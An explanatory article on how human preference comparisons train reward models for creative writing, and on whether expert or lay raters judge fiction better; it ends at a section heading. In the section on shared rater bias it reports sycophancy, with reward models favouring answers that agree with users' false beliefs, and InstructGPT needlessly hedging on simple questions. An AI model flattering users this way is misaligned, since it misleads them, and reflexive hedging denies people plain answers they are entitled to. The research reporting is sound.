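# Rater expertise and the judging of creative writing in preference data

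## How comparisons between stories become a training reward

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of existing writing. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. Much of this training relies on preference data, which records people's choices of the better of two answers to the same request. Developers usually apply this data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second model to predict the human choices, then train the language model to produce text that the second model scores highly.

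In mathematics or programming, developers can check many answers automatically. For stories and poems, human choices are almost the only signal of quality, so it matters who makes them. Companies have usually hired generalist raters, who are paid annotators selected for literacy and reliability rather than training in writing. Those recruited through open online platforms are also called crowdworkers. An expert rater has professional or advanced training in writing, although the threshold varies widely between studies. Whether experts are worth their price depends partly on how raters' choices are turned into a training reward, a process that mostly involves fairly simple mathematics.

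### From one prompt to a score

A language model picks each word partly at random, so a developer who runs the prompt "write a story about a lighthouse keeper" twice gets two different stories. In story A, the keeper might save a ship in a storm and find that he is less alone than he thought. Story B might consist of thirty logbook entries about oil and weather, from which the reader slowly works out that the keeper's wife has left the island. If a rater reads both and chooses A, the prompt, the two stories and the label "A preferred" make up one preference pair.

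Developers ask raters to compare texts rather than mark them out of ten because people struggle to give consistent marks on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in early trials at OpenAI, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their raters judged very short pieces of fiction. The model continued a short excerpt from a collection of books for 24 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and raters picked the best of four continuations for positive mood or for vivid description. After the model was trained on only 5,000 such choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% to 88% of the time. Twenty-four tokens is about a sentence, so the result has no bearing on plot or character.

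A single choice is worth very little. The developer collects thousands of them over many prompts and trains the second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and one text and returns a number. The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952. If the reward model gives the two stories the scores r(A) and r(B), then the probability that a rater prefers A is

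P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two stories with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring story a 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every story's score changes none of them, and a score of 4 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore describes the reward model as a proxy and not "an absolute measurement device".

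Training adjusts the scores one pair of stories at a time. Suppose the reward model scores story A one point above story B, which means it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Training widens the gap by an amount proportional to 27% when a rater chooses A, and narrows it by an amount proportional to 73% when a rater chooses B. If 73 in 100 raters choose A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at about one point.

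The score therefore reflects only how many readers preferred each story. A story that 73 readers in 100 find marginally smoother earns the same lead as one that 73 in 100 find far better. Some developers also ask raters how strong their preferences are. The AI company Anthropic did this for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

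In practice, most pairs of stories get only one label. The reward model has to generalise from whatever the winning texts have in common, including length if the winners tend to be longer.

### The update and its brake

In the last stage the language model generates new lighthouse stories, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm raises the probability of the kind of text that scored well. The developer also charges the language model for drifting away from its starting point. The aim, in words, is the highest average score minus a penalty for the distance travelled. As a formula:

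maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt, y is the story, π is the language model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. E is the average over prompts and over the stories that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over stories that π produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between a story's probability under π and its probability under π₀. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the size of the penalty for diverging from π₀.

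Ziegler and colleagues used this KL penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the language model near the kind of text on which the raters' choices are informative. In their fiction task, the raters judged style alone, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

Even with this penalty, small leads in score can turn into large differences in what a model writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution of this objective, which multiplies the starting probability of each text by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β at 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of story A over story B by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Actual training only approximates this solution.

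### Why the rater's taste becomes the target

A task with an answer key needs none of this apparatus. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which aims to bring the reliability of such tasks to writing, gives the usual rule for them, a reward of 1 if the answer matches the correct one and −1 otherwise. The lighthouse prompt has no correct story to match. Some parts of a writing request can be checked, such as a word limit or a requested character, and *RLMR* (2025) uses a separate model to turn those demands into a checklist, but a dull story can satisfy every item. For the rest, *RLMR* uses a Bradley–Terry reward model and 200,000 human-labelled pairs.

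*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that preference labels are human judgements influenced by instructions, time pressure and culture, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. If they disagree on a factual question, someone can check later which of them was right, but no such check exists for a preference between two stories. The training process treats whichever story the rater preferred as good.

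Prizes and reputations arguably give literature something like an answer key. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses this idea to avoid collecting new expert labels. It trains its scorer to rate prize-winning fiction, published papers and peer-reviewed encyclopedia articles above the output of current models. This is probably cheaper than hiring novelists, but it still relies on the taste of juries and editors.

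### Whom the early projects hired, and what they asked

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's retrained version of GPT-3 and the standard historical example of RLHF. Requests to generate text, a category that includes stories, made up 45.6% of the prompts used for the reward model, and the instructions to raters included "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example task.

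OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them when flagging sensitive text and when ranking answers by overall quality, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. They also graded the candidate's own written replies to delicate prompts on a seven-point scale, with a soft cutoff of 6, and asked for which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The screening did not test whether a candidate could tell a good story from a merely competent one, and the ranking test favoured people who already ranked answers as the researchers did.

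Each rater then ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The instructions for the final evaluations asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, with clear language and no rambling. When labelling the training data, raters put helpfulness first. In borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help with the task. That question is sensible for an email but an odd way to judge the logbook story, where it would give a conscientious rater some reason to pick the rescue.

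Anthropic's researchers took nearly the opposite approach in the same year. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, so they spot-checked their most prolific crowdworkers' dialogues for sophistication and variety, and largely let these workers decide what "helpful" meant. When the researchers later compared labels, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they called poor. Their guess resembles the argument for expert raters. The 63% figure is weak evidence against that argument, though, because the task was general conversation and the researchers compared the workers' judgments only with their own.

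Later projects on fiction have asked more specialised raters narrower questions. The raters for *RLMR* chose between two texts on quality, style and reading experience, as well as on how well each followed the prompt. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) had professional screenwriters label the 500 story pairs used to test its reward model. *Writing-Zero* changed the scorer too, training a model to critique and compare two texts instead of returning only a number for each. General-purpose scorers still judge stories poorly. When *StoryAlign* (2026) tested existing ones on human preferences between stories, the best reached 66.3% accuracy, and they generally favoured the more fluent story.

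### Measuring agreement

Ouyang and colleagues reported that their training raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and called the rate quite high. Raw percentages flatter, because two people who toss coins over a choice of two will agree half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 60% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.2. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. The same 60% gives a higher kappa when there are more options, because chance agreement is lower. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, where chance would give 25%, so their kappa was about 0.47.

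Rough kappas for the early projects can be calculated from their published agreement percentages. The table includes OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The chance levels are based on guesses spread evenly over the options, which is only approximate for InstructGPT because its raters could declare ties.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | By chance | Kappa |
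|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with raters, on mood | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with raters | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with one another | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with raters | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

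Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) warn in *Common Law Annotations* that agreement between raters does not establish that their labels are valid. For InstructGPT, for example, OpenAI hired a second group of raters without a screening test, and they agreed with one another more often (77.3%) than the screened group did. In the summary project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed together. The discussion may have improved their judgement, or it may only have made their answers more alike.

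### Random error and shared bias

A tired rater who clicks without reading is as likely to choose story A as story B. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models such a rater as alternating between careful and random labeling. Suppose 73% of careful readers prefer story A, and 40% of all labels are random. A then wins about 64% of the time, and its lead in score shrinks from 1 to 0.57. A still ranks higher, and more labels will make that ranking more certain.

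Experiments on general tasks suggest that reward models can tolerate considerable label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels corrupted at random still scored 0.804 on a standard test where chance is 0.5, close to the result with clean labels. The score fell to 0.532 only when every label was random. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that its main trend held when noise altered 33.6% of 300,000 labels, though the fit was looser and more comparisons may be needed for the noise to average out.

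Noise is harder to identify in judgments of fiction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset are noisy, and notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Some disagreement over a story will come from carelessness and some from real differences in taste, so a cleaning method that removes both may discard valid preferences. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that, for summaries, training on pairs with a range of agreement levels gave better results than training only on pairs with high agreement.

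When many raters lean in the same direction, their shared bias changes what the reward model rewards. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this had happened with InstructGPT, which hedged on simple questions. When a user asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers had told raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and they thought the reward model had learned to reward hedging from the resulting labels.

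*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic for raters under stress. If stress affects a fifth of the labels and makes one type of answer 15 percentage points more likely to win in those labels, an otherwise even contest becomes 53 to 47, a score gap of 0.12. The effect is hypothetical and the paper does not measure it, but the same arithmetic applies to any preference raters share, including one for smooth prose. More labels from the same sort of rater would make the estimate of the gap more precise without removing it. With β at 0.1, training on that gap would more than triple the odds of the favoured type.

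Shapira and colleagues tested the last step on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. For each prompt containing a false belief, they sampled 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to those prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, larger batches produced more sycophancy. On the other prompts, larger batches produced less. The experiment covers only what happens once a reward is biased. The claim that the bias comes from raters rests on the paper's mathematical argument, and the paper does not address fiction.

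Hiring more raters per pair reduces random errors but can amplify a bias the raters share. In the summary project, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, because independent errors tend to cancel. But if each of three raters has a 60% chance of choosing the smoother of two equally good stories, the majority will choose it 65% of the time. Kappa can't reveal this bias, because raters who share it agree with one another. Detecting it requires giving the same stories to a different kind of reader, and for fiction the obvious candidates are trained writers.

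## What generalist raters can and cannot judge in fiction and poetry

Since about 2020, researchers have given the same fiction to ordinary raters and to more experienced readers, and the two groups have often disagreed. Depending on the study, the "experts" were hobbyists who write fiction together online, certified English teachers, or students from selective creative writing programmes. Early studies used weak language models whose stories were often incoherent, so a good rater mainly had to notice nonsense. Recent studies ask raters to choose between two competent passages, which is harder and closer to the work of labelling preference pairs today.

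### Crowdworkers, hobby writers and teachers

Storium is a website where small groups take turns writing long stories together. In *STORIUM* (2020), Akoury, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest the next entry in these stories. The site's writers rated the suggestions they asked for. To find out whether crowdworkers could do the same job, the researchers posted 100 entries from each of two versions of the model on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected three judgements of each entry.

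The workers agreed little in their ratings of fluency, coherence, likability and relevance to the story so far, with kappa between 0.07 and 0.20. The platform's records suggested that they spent ten minutes on each task, but the gaps between submissions showed that they were accepting several tasks at once, waiting, and then submitting them in quick succession. Most had not read the story context.

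The researchers then repeated the test without the context or the question about relevance. For the two versions of the model, kappa for fluency rose from 0.17 and 0.11 to 0.46 and 0.33, and the average fluency scores came close to those given by Storium's authors. Kappa for coherence rose less, to 0.27 and 0.23, and kappa for likability reached only 0.12 and 0.16. Without the context to read, crowdworkers could judge whether sentences read smoothly, but they still did not agree on which entries were enjoyable. It is unknown whether Storium's authors would have agreed with one another, because each rated suggestions for their own stories.

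A second comparison used shorter texts and a clearer group of experts. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared 200 story openings by Reddit users with 200 by GPT-2, none longer than 150 words. Crowdworkers and three English teachers scored them from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt. Each teacher had a degree or certificate in teaching English to speakers of other languages, which is a qualification for finding faults in students' prose but little evidence of literary taste.

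Crowdworkers who saw one story at a time gave the human and machine stories similar scores. On one of the three days of testing, human stories averaged 3.92 for coherence, against 3.82 for GPT-2's. The teachers also saw one story at a time, but they separated the two clearly:

| Quality | Teachers: human stories | Teachers: GPT-2 stories | Crowdworkers, side by side: human stories | Crowdworkers, side by side: GPT-2 stories |
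|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 4.50 | 4.56 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| Coherence | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Relevance | 3.82 | 2.54 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Likability | 3.69 | 2.96 | 3.48 | 2.99 |

The last two columns come from a further test in which new crowdworkers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together. They found the same differences as the teachers, though smaller ones, so the earlier crowdworkers had apparently lacked a point of comparison more than the ability to judge. Some of the teachers' advantage was probably practice, since they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle their scale, and most crowdworkers rated only one or two. Raters of preference pairs always have a point of comparison because they see two texts together.

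Even the expert teachers did not agree about which stories were likable, although on average they liked the human stories more. Karpinska and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance level. For likability, alpha was −0.01 on the human stories and −0.07 on GPT-2's. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 of their largest disagreements and settled about 80% of them, but the researchers had left likability out of the meeting because they considered it too subjective.

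In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023), three English teachers also rated human stories above GPT-2's, as did ChatGPT. By then, GPT-2's fiction was easy to tell from a person's, so telling them apart was weak evidence that a rater could recognize good writing.

### When the prose is fluent

Better models made fewer obvious errors. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked people without special training whether a person or a machine had written stories, news articles and recipes. When the machine text came from GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, participants did no better than chance. The researchers tried three kinds of quick training, and the best raised accuracy to only about 55%.

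A reader could fail to identify a text's author and still be an excellent judge of its quality, so the reasons the raters gave are more relevant here. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that Clark and colleagues' crowdworkers were more likely to base their judgements on a text's form than on its content. The survey also cites work in which crowdworkers found it very hard to judge whether a text was useful or repeated itself, and which recommended experts for those questions. Form is a reasonable guide to quality when bad stories are ungrammatical, but not when every story is fluent.

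The problem is clearer in poetry. Porter and Machery (2024) collected poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT write others in each poet's style. In their first experiment, 1,634 people who were not poetry experts judged which poems were human. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and were more likely to call a ChatGPT poem human than a poem by a real poet. In a second experiment, 696 people rated the ChatGPT poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

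Porter and Machery propose that readers enjoyed the machine's poems because they were easier to understand, assumed that the poems they enjoyed were human, and mistook the difficulty of the real poems for machine-made incoherence. This fits a score below 50%, which guessing alone would be unlikely to produce with so many readers. However, the study had no expert group, so it cannot show whether trained readers would have done better. Some of the difficulty may also have come from unfamiliar older language, such as Chaucer's Middle English.

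### Trained writers and lay judges on the same pairs

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of expert and lay judges. Of its 28 expert raters, 27 had completed or were studying for an MFA (the usual American graduate degree in creative writing) at programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop, and the other was a doctoral-level English scholar. Almost all had published fiction in literary magazines. The 131 lay judges came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. They were college-educated, were born in the United States or Britain, and had a perfect record of accepted work on the site.

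The texts were imitations of 50 admired authors, including Han Kang, George Saunders and Marilynne Robinson. For each author, the researchers chose a real passage and summarized its content in detail. Three of the expert writers then read 20 samples of the author's work and wrote their own version of the passage in the author's style, in 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples. This produced 150 pairs, each with a trained writer's version and a language model's version of the same content.

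Judges read pairs of texts without knowing who or what had written either one. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the original author's style. For the style question, they also saw the original passage. Three experts and five lay judges voted on each pair, and the majority decided.

In one pair of passages, a human writer and Gemini each imitated the essayist Roxane Gay on being an imperfect feminist. The human version put its narrator on a subway platform, nodding along to a misogynistic song she disapproved of, and ended by comparing her to a rat on the tracks. Gemini's version listed her contradictions and called them a mess, a paradox, a kaleidoscope and a jumble. All three experts chose the human version, and one complained of losing count of the repetitions in Gemini's.

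Experts preferred the human text for quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, while lay judges preferred it in 44.0%. In a second set of 90 pairs, the researchers replaced the prompted models with versions of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the complete books of 30 living authors.

| AI text | Question | Experts chose the human text | Lay judges chose the human text |
|---|---|---|---|
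| Prompted | Writing quality | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted | Closeness to the author's style | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Fine-tuned | Writing quality | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Closeness to the author's style | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts also agreed with one another far more than lay judges did. Across both sets of pairs, kappa for writing quality and style ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay judges.

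The gap between the groups on prompted text is far too large to be luck. These figures are weaker evidence that lay judges preferred the AI text. They chose the human text in 66 of 150 pairs, and coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six.

### The companion paper

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports on 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 lay readers. Its expert votes appear to be the same ones reported in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper, so they should count once. Both papers cover the same 50 authors and the same 150 prompted and 90 fine-tuned pairs, and they give the same ethics approval number and the same kappas for the experts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also describe the other paper as an analysis of a larger dataset. The larger lay panel, with 19 to 21 readers for each pair instead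 of five, does add evidence about lay taste, although the texts are the same.

With that panel, lay readers clearly preferred prompted AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.82, but the AI text's share of choices was smaller than the roughly 65% this suggests. For the fine-tuned texts, they report an odds ratio of 1.87 and a 58% chance that an expert picks the AI text. Those two numbers are consistent if the ratio is the AI text's odds of winning (58 to 42) divided by the human text's odds (42 to 58). On that reading, a single lay reader chose the prompted AI text about 57% of the time.

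Applying the same conversion to the experts' odds ratio of 0.13 gives a single expert about a 73% chance of choosing the human text. Majority voting among three such experts would raise that to about 82%, close to the published 82.7%. Individual experts and lay readers were therefore about 30 percentage points apart on the prompted pairs, which is less than the 39 points in the headline figures but still a very large difference for two groups reading identical texts.

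Among the prompted models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the experts, while GPT-4o did best with the lay judges, even though it beat the human text in only 12% of the experts' decisions. This difference matters for reward models because both texts in a preference pair usually come from a language model. The evidence is indirect, since each model was compared with human writers in 50 pairs and never with another model. But it suggests that lay labels could push training towards the kind of prose that trained writers like least.

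### The reasons each group gave

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences and cite the text. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed, was well organised or was easy to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage moving or powerful without saying what made it so. David Foster Wallace was famous for long sentences, but one lay judge asked why the sentences in an imitation of him were so unbearably long.

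The experts wrote more, an average of 126 words against 79, and quoted more. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the details revealed about a character, and whether an image conveyed the theme or was only decorative. They often singled out the same feature independently. For example, two experts who read an imitation of Annie Ernaux both objected that the weaker version explained class differences that the characters' behaviour had already shown.

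Comparing two imitations of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, an expert preferred the one with the odder narrative voice because its internet slang and self-mockery brought the main character to life. A lay judge found that version hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the one in simple language. The lay judge had noticed the voice too, but took it as an obstacle rather than as evidence about the character.

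Experts and lay judges sometimes agreed. On an imitation of Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay judge both chose the fine-tuned model's passage. The expert pointed to the rhythm of its repeated clauses, while the lay judge called it poetic and quoted a sentence about a berry. The lay judge had noticed a real quality of the passage but said less about it.

These explanations are weaker evidence of perception than they seem. MFA students spend years in workshops where they learn to justify their opinions of one another's prose, and all of the writers in this study had teaching experience. A reader may respond to a shift in point of view without knowing the term for it.

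The wording of the question probably also shaped the answers. Judges were asked to rate quality by considering coherence (ideas that flow together), fluency (natural and smooth writing) and effectiveness (achieving the text's goals), so a lay judge who praised flow was following the instructions. The experts saw the same question but often wrote about other things, so the groups may have differed partly because they took it more or less literally. A question about originality or voice might have narrowed the gap, but neither paper tested one.

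### What the reversal after fine-tuning changes

Once GPT-4o had trained on an author's books, the experts preferred the AI text for quality in 62.2% of pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%. In one pair of passages imitating George Saunders, a man in a garage plans to assassinate a political leader. The trained human writer gave him short, efficient thoughts. The fine-tuned model had him eat biscuits, listen to traffic reports and justify himself to God in a rush of rhetorical questions. All three experts chose the model's version, and one praised the biscuits for what they revealed about the character.

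The reversal rules out one simple explanation of the earlier result, that trained writers always prefer human prose. It also shows that lay readers could recognize differences in style when they had the original passage to compare against and the difference was large enough. On stylistic closeness, they were evenly split between human and prompted AI text, but they picked the fine-tuned text in 80% of pairs, almost the same rate as the experts.

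Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between expert and lay readers after fine-tuning. With more lay readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found a difference, though it was smaller than before fine-tuning. Lay readers chose the fine-tuned text for quality about 70% of the time, and experts chose it about 58% of the time.

Easy prose could sway the experts too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of them and told them which texts the AI had written. One admitted looking mainly for readability and worried about having passed over something more unusual for something easier. Another observed that readers respond well to smooth, polished writing at first glance, especially in short pieces without context. Training may weaken this preference without removing it, which is one reason some projects control for polish separately.

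### How far to trust the comparison

The prompted models in this study all date from 2024, and newer ones may write with fewer of the habits the experts disliked. The 82.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how today's models would compare with trained writers. The comparison between experts and lay judges is somewhat more reliable because both groups read the same texts, but the fine-tuned pairs show that the gap between them depends heavily on the kind of AI prose. It was widest when the AI text was smooth and full of clichés.

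The expert judges had also written the human texts. None judged their own work, but they judged the work of people with similar training, and many came from the same few programmes. They may have recognised a house style and approved of it. Some of them raised this worry in the interviews. One said that an MFA pushes students to write in a specific and slightly odd way, and another compared the sameness of AI prose with the sameness that American programmes encourage. Shared training may also explain the high agreement among experts, since people who trained together tend to agree whether or not they are right. A stronger design would have used separate judges, such as editors, critics or writers from elsewhere.

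Experts may also have marked down prose that sounded like AI, whatever its quality. The judges were never told that any text came from a machine, but several writers said afterwards that they had thought they could recognise AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the texts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. It flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly it flagged a prompted text, the less often experts chose it, while lay readers' choices were far less closely related to the score. A measure of clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between the score and the experts' choices, so much of what the experts disliked could be a general AI style.

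Dislike of the usual signs of machine writing cannot fully explain why experts agreed with one another. Their kappa on writing quality rose from 0.41 for prompted pairs to 0.67 for fine-tuned pairs, where those signs had nearly disappeared, so they were evidently agreeing about something else in the prose. However, the 90 fine-tuned pairs contained only 30 different AI passages, each matched with three human texts, so this evidence covers fewer texts than the number of pairs suggests.

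The passages were short and the researchers supplied their content, so judges never had to decide whether a plot surprised them, a character changed or an ending worked. Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that their conclusions do not extend to long works. Experts might have a larger advantage when judging a whole story, because a reader has to hold the structure in mind, or a smaller one, because almost anyone can tell when a plot has stopped making sense. Neither paper provides evidence on this.

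### Inattention, low pay and missing context

A sceptic could attribute all of these failures to working conditions rather than taste. Crowdworkers are poorly paid, they rush, and researchers often show them only a fragment of a longer work. If those conditions cause the failures, the remedy is to improve the conditions rather than hire novelists as raters.

Crowdworkers in the early studies often did not read carefully. Those in the Storium study skipped the context, and their agreement about fluency more than doubled when the researchers removed it. Karpinska and colleagues found one worker whose recorded time averaged six minutes a story but whose real median was 13 seconds. Across their experiments, about 42% of ratings came from workers with a median time below 40 seconds. *COMPASS* (2022), a paper on software that helps novelists find gaps in their plots, describes an earlier experiment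 that hid a check question among eleven story questions. Workers' answers to it were close to random.

Low pay is a weaker explanation. Akoury and colleagues set their payment at an estimated $15 an hour, and Karpinska and colleagues aimed for at least $14. The problem was at least partly that workers were paid per story, so they could raise their hourly rate by hurrying. Stricter entry requirements did little to help. When Karpinska and colleagues accepted only workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, they still had to discard 35% of the ratings. The teachers were not very expensive either. Having three of them rate 200 stories cost $187.50, compared with $144 for three workers on Mechanical Turk.

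The objection is much weaker for the trained writers and lay judges. Lay readers earned about $15 an hour, saw complete passages and had to explain their choices in writing. For the larger panel, the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons. Random clicking can only shrink a preference, so it cannot have produced the lay readers' preference for AI text. If 40% of the lay votes had been random, the careful readers would have had to choose AI about 62% of the time to give the observed 57%, and removing the careless readers would widen the gap with the experts.

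Hurried reading is harder to dismiss. Two passages could total 900 words, which most people need three or four minutes to read, so a 30-second cutoff catches only the most blatant cheats. Someone who skims both passages will understand the plain one but not the difficult one, and so will sincerely prefer the plain one. Skimming would therefore tilt the votes in one direction, as a shared taste would. The experts also had more reason to read slowly, because they received $75 for ten quality comparisons and knew that the researchers valued their judgement.

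An experiment could separate the two explanations by paying lay readers the experts' rate and making them read at the experts' pace, or by giving experts only a minute per pair. Neither paper did this. For now, inattention and missing context explain most of the low agreement in the Mechanical Turk studies. They explain the preference for AI prose among Prolific readers only if skimming favours easy text, which is plausible but untested. The texts in the poetry study were short, so readers had less opportunity to skim, but they may have lacked the background needed to understand some of the older poems.

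### Why more votes may not help

Majority voting strengthens any lean that raters share, so it helps only when each rater is more likely than not to make the choice the developer wants. Suppose the developer wants to match the choices of trained writers, and each lay rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the text that trained writers would choose. A majority of five lay raters would then choose that text about 68% of the time.

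If each rater has a 44% chance of being right, the same sum is 26.7% plus 10.5% plus 1.6%, or about 39%. The majority is then wrong more often than a single rater, and adding raters makes it worse. Single lay readers chose the human text over prompted AI roughly 43% of the time. At that rate, a majority of 19 independent readers would choose it about 27% of the time.

Real results would be less extreme, because pairs differ. Extra votes make labels more reliable when lay readers and experts agree, but if most lay readers prefer the text that experts reject, extra votes make that text more likely to win.

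A reward model will learn an overall preference in lay readers' votes even when the readers show little agreement. With a kappa of 0.08, readers can disagree about almost every pair and still choose the AI text 57% of the time overall, so their votes don't cancel out as pure noise would.

Whether that is a mistake depends on whose preference the developer wanted to record. Chakrabarty and colleagues regard college-educated lay readers as closer to the book-buying public than MFA students are. They cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI versions. The quiz-takers were self-selected, so the figure is only a rough check. But if the goal is to please readers like these, the 44% chance of a right answer in the example becomes 56%, and every additional vote helps.

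## Deciding whose judgement the labels should record

Before hiring anyone, a developer has to decide whether to record the preferences of ordinary readers, trained writers, editors who select work for publication, or the particular user who asked for the story. The developer can't detect a bad choice from the labels later, because a reward model trained on lay readers' choices will do well on a test made from other lay readers' choices, even if trained writers dislike the stories it favours.

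### The case for each judge

The simplest argument for recording ordinary readers' judgement is that most stories are for them. *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the point with film prizes. The People's Choice Awards poll the public, the Academy Awards rely on people in the industry, and the results often differ. A studio that wants to predict ticket sales may do better to ask the public.

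The same reasoning covers the lay preference for clear prose. Calling a preference an error implies that the reader missed something that would have changed the choice. That is true of a reader who overlooks a hole in the plot, but not of one who understands both passages and prefers the one that needs no rereading. Writing teachers also reward clarity, so it would be strange to attribute a lay reader's preference for it to ignorance. *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023), for example, scored stories with a university marking scheme that draws on Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style* and George Orwell's rules for clear, concrete prose.

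A rater's choice may not capture taste well. After a few minutes with two passages, a rater can tell which was easier to like straight away, but perhaps not which they would remember or recommend. A rater also reads a smooth, tidy story as one of a handful, while a regular user of the model may get the same smoothness every day.

One reason to use trained writers as raters is that they usually agree with one another more than lay readers do, so a developer needs fewer labels to find out what they prefer. They can also detect more, such as a stock phrase that looks fresh to someone who has read fewer stories. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, argue that the most valid judgement of a creative work is the collective opinion of the experts in its field at the time. If a developer follows this view, many users may like the results less, at least at first.

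Unlike lay judges and novelists, editors choose writing on behalf of other people and lose money or subscribers when they choose badly. They also read submissions in bulk, and the competent, forgettable ones probably resemble a language model's output more closely than prize-winning fiction does. But an editor's decision to publish also depends on what the magazine ran last month and how well known the author is, so a developer would want the editor's opinion of the text alone. There is little direct evidence about editors as judges. Some expert panels include editors or literary agents, but mix them with critics and teachers.

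The user who made a request is the only person who knows what it was for. A poem for a colleague's retirement may need a private joke that any outside judge would mark down. Recording each user's own choices also removes the need for a common standard. However, most users will supply few choices, and a user who receives only the kinds of story they have already chosen may never come across another kind they would have learned to like.

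### Creativity as what suitable judges agree on

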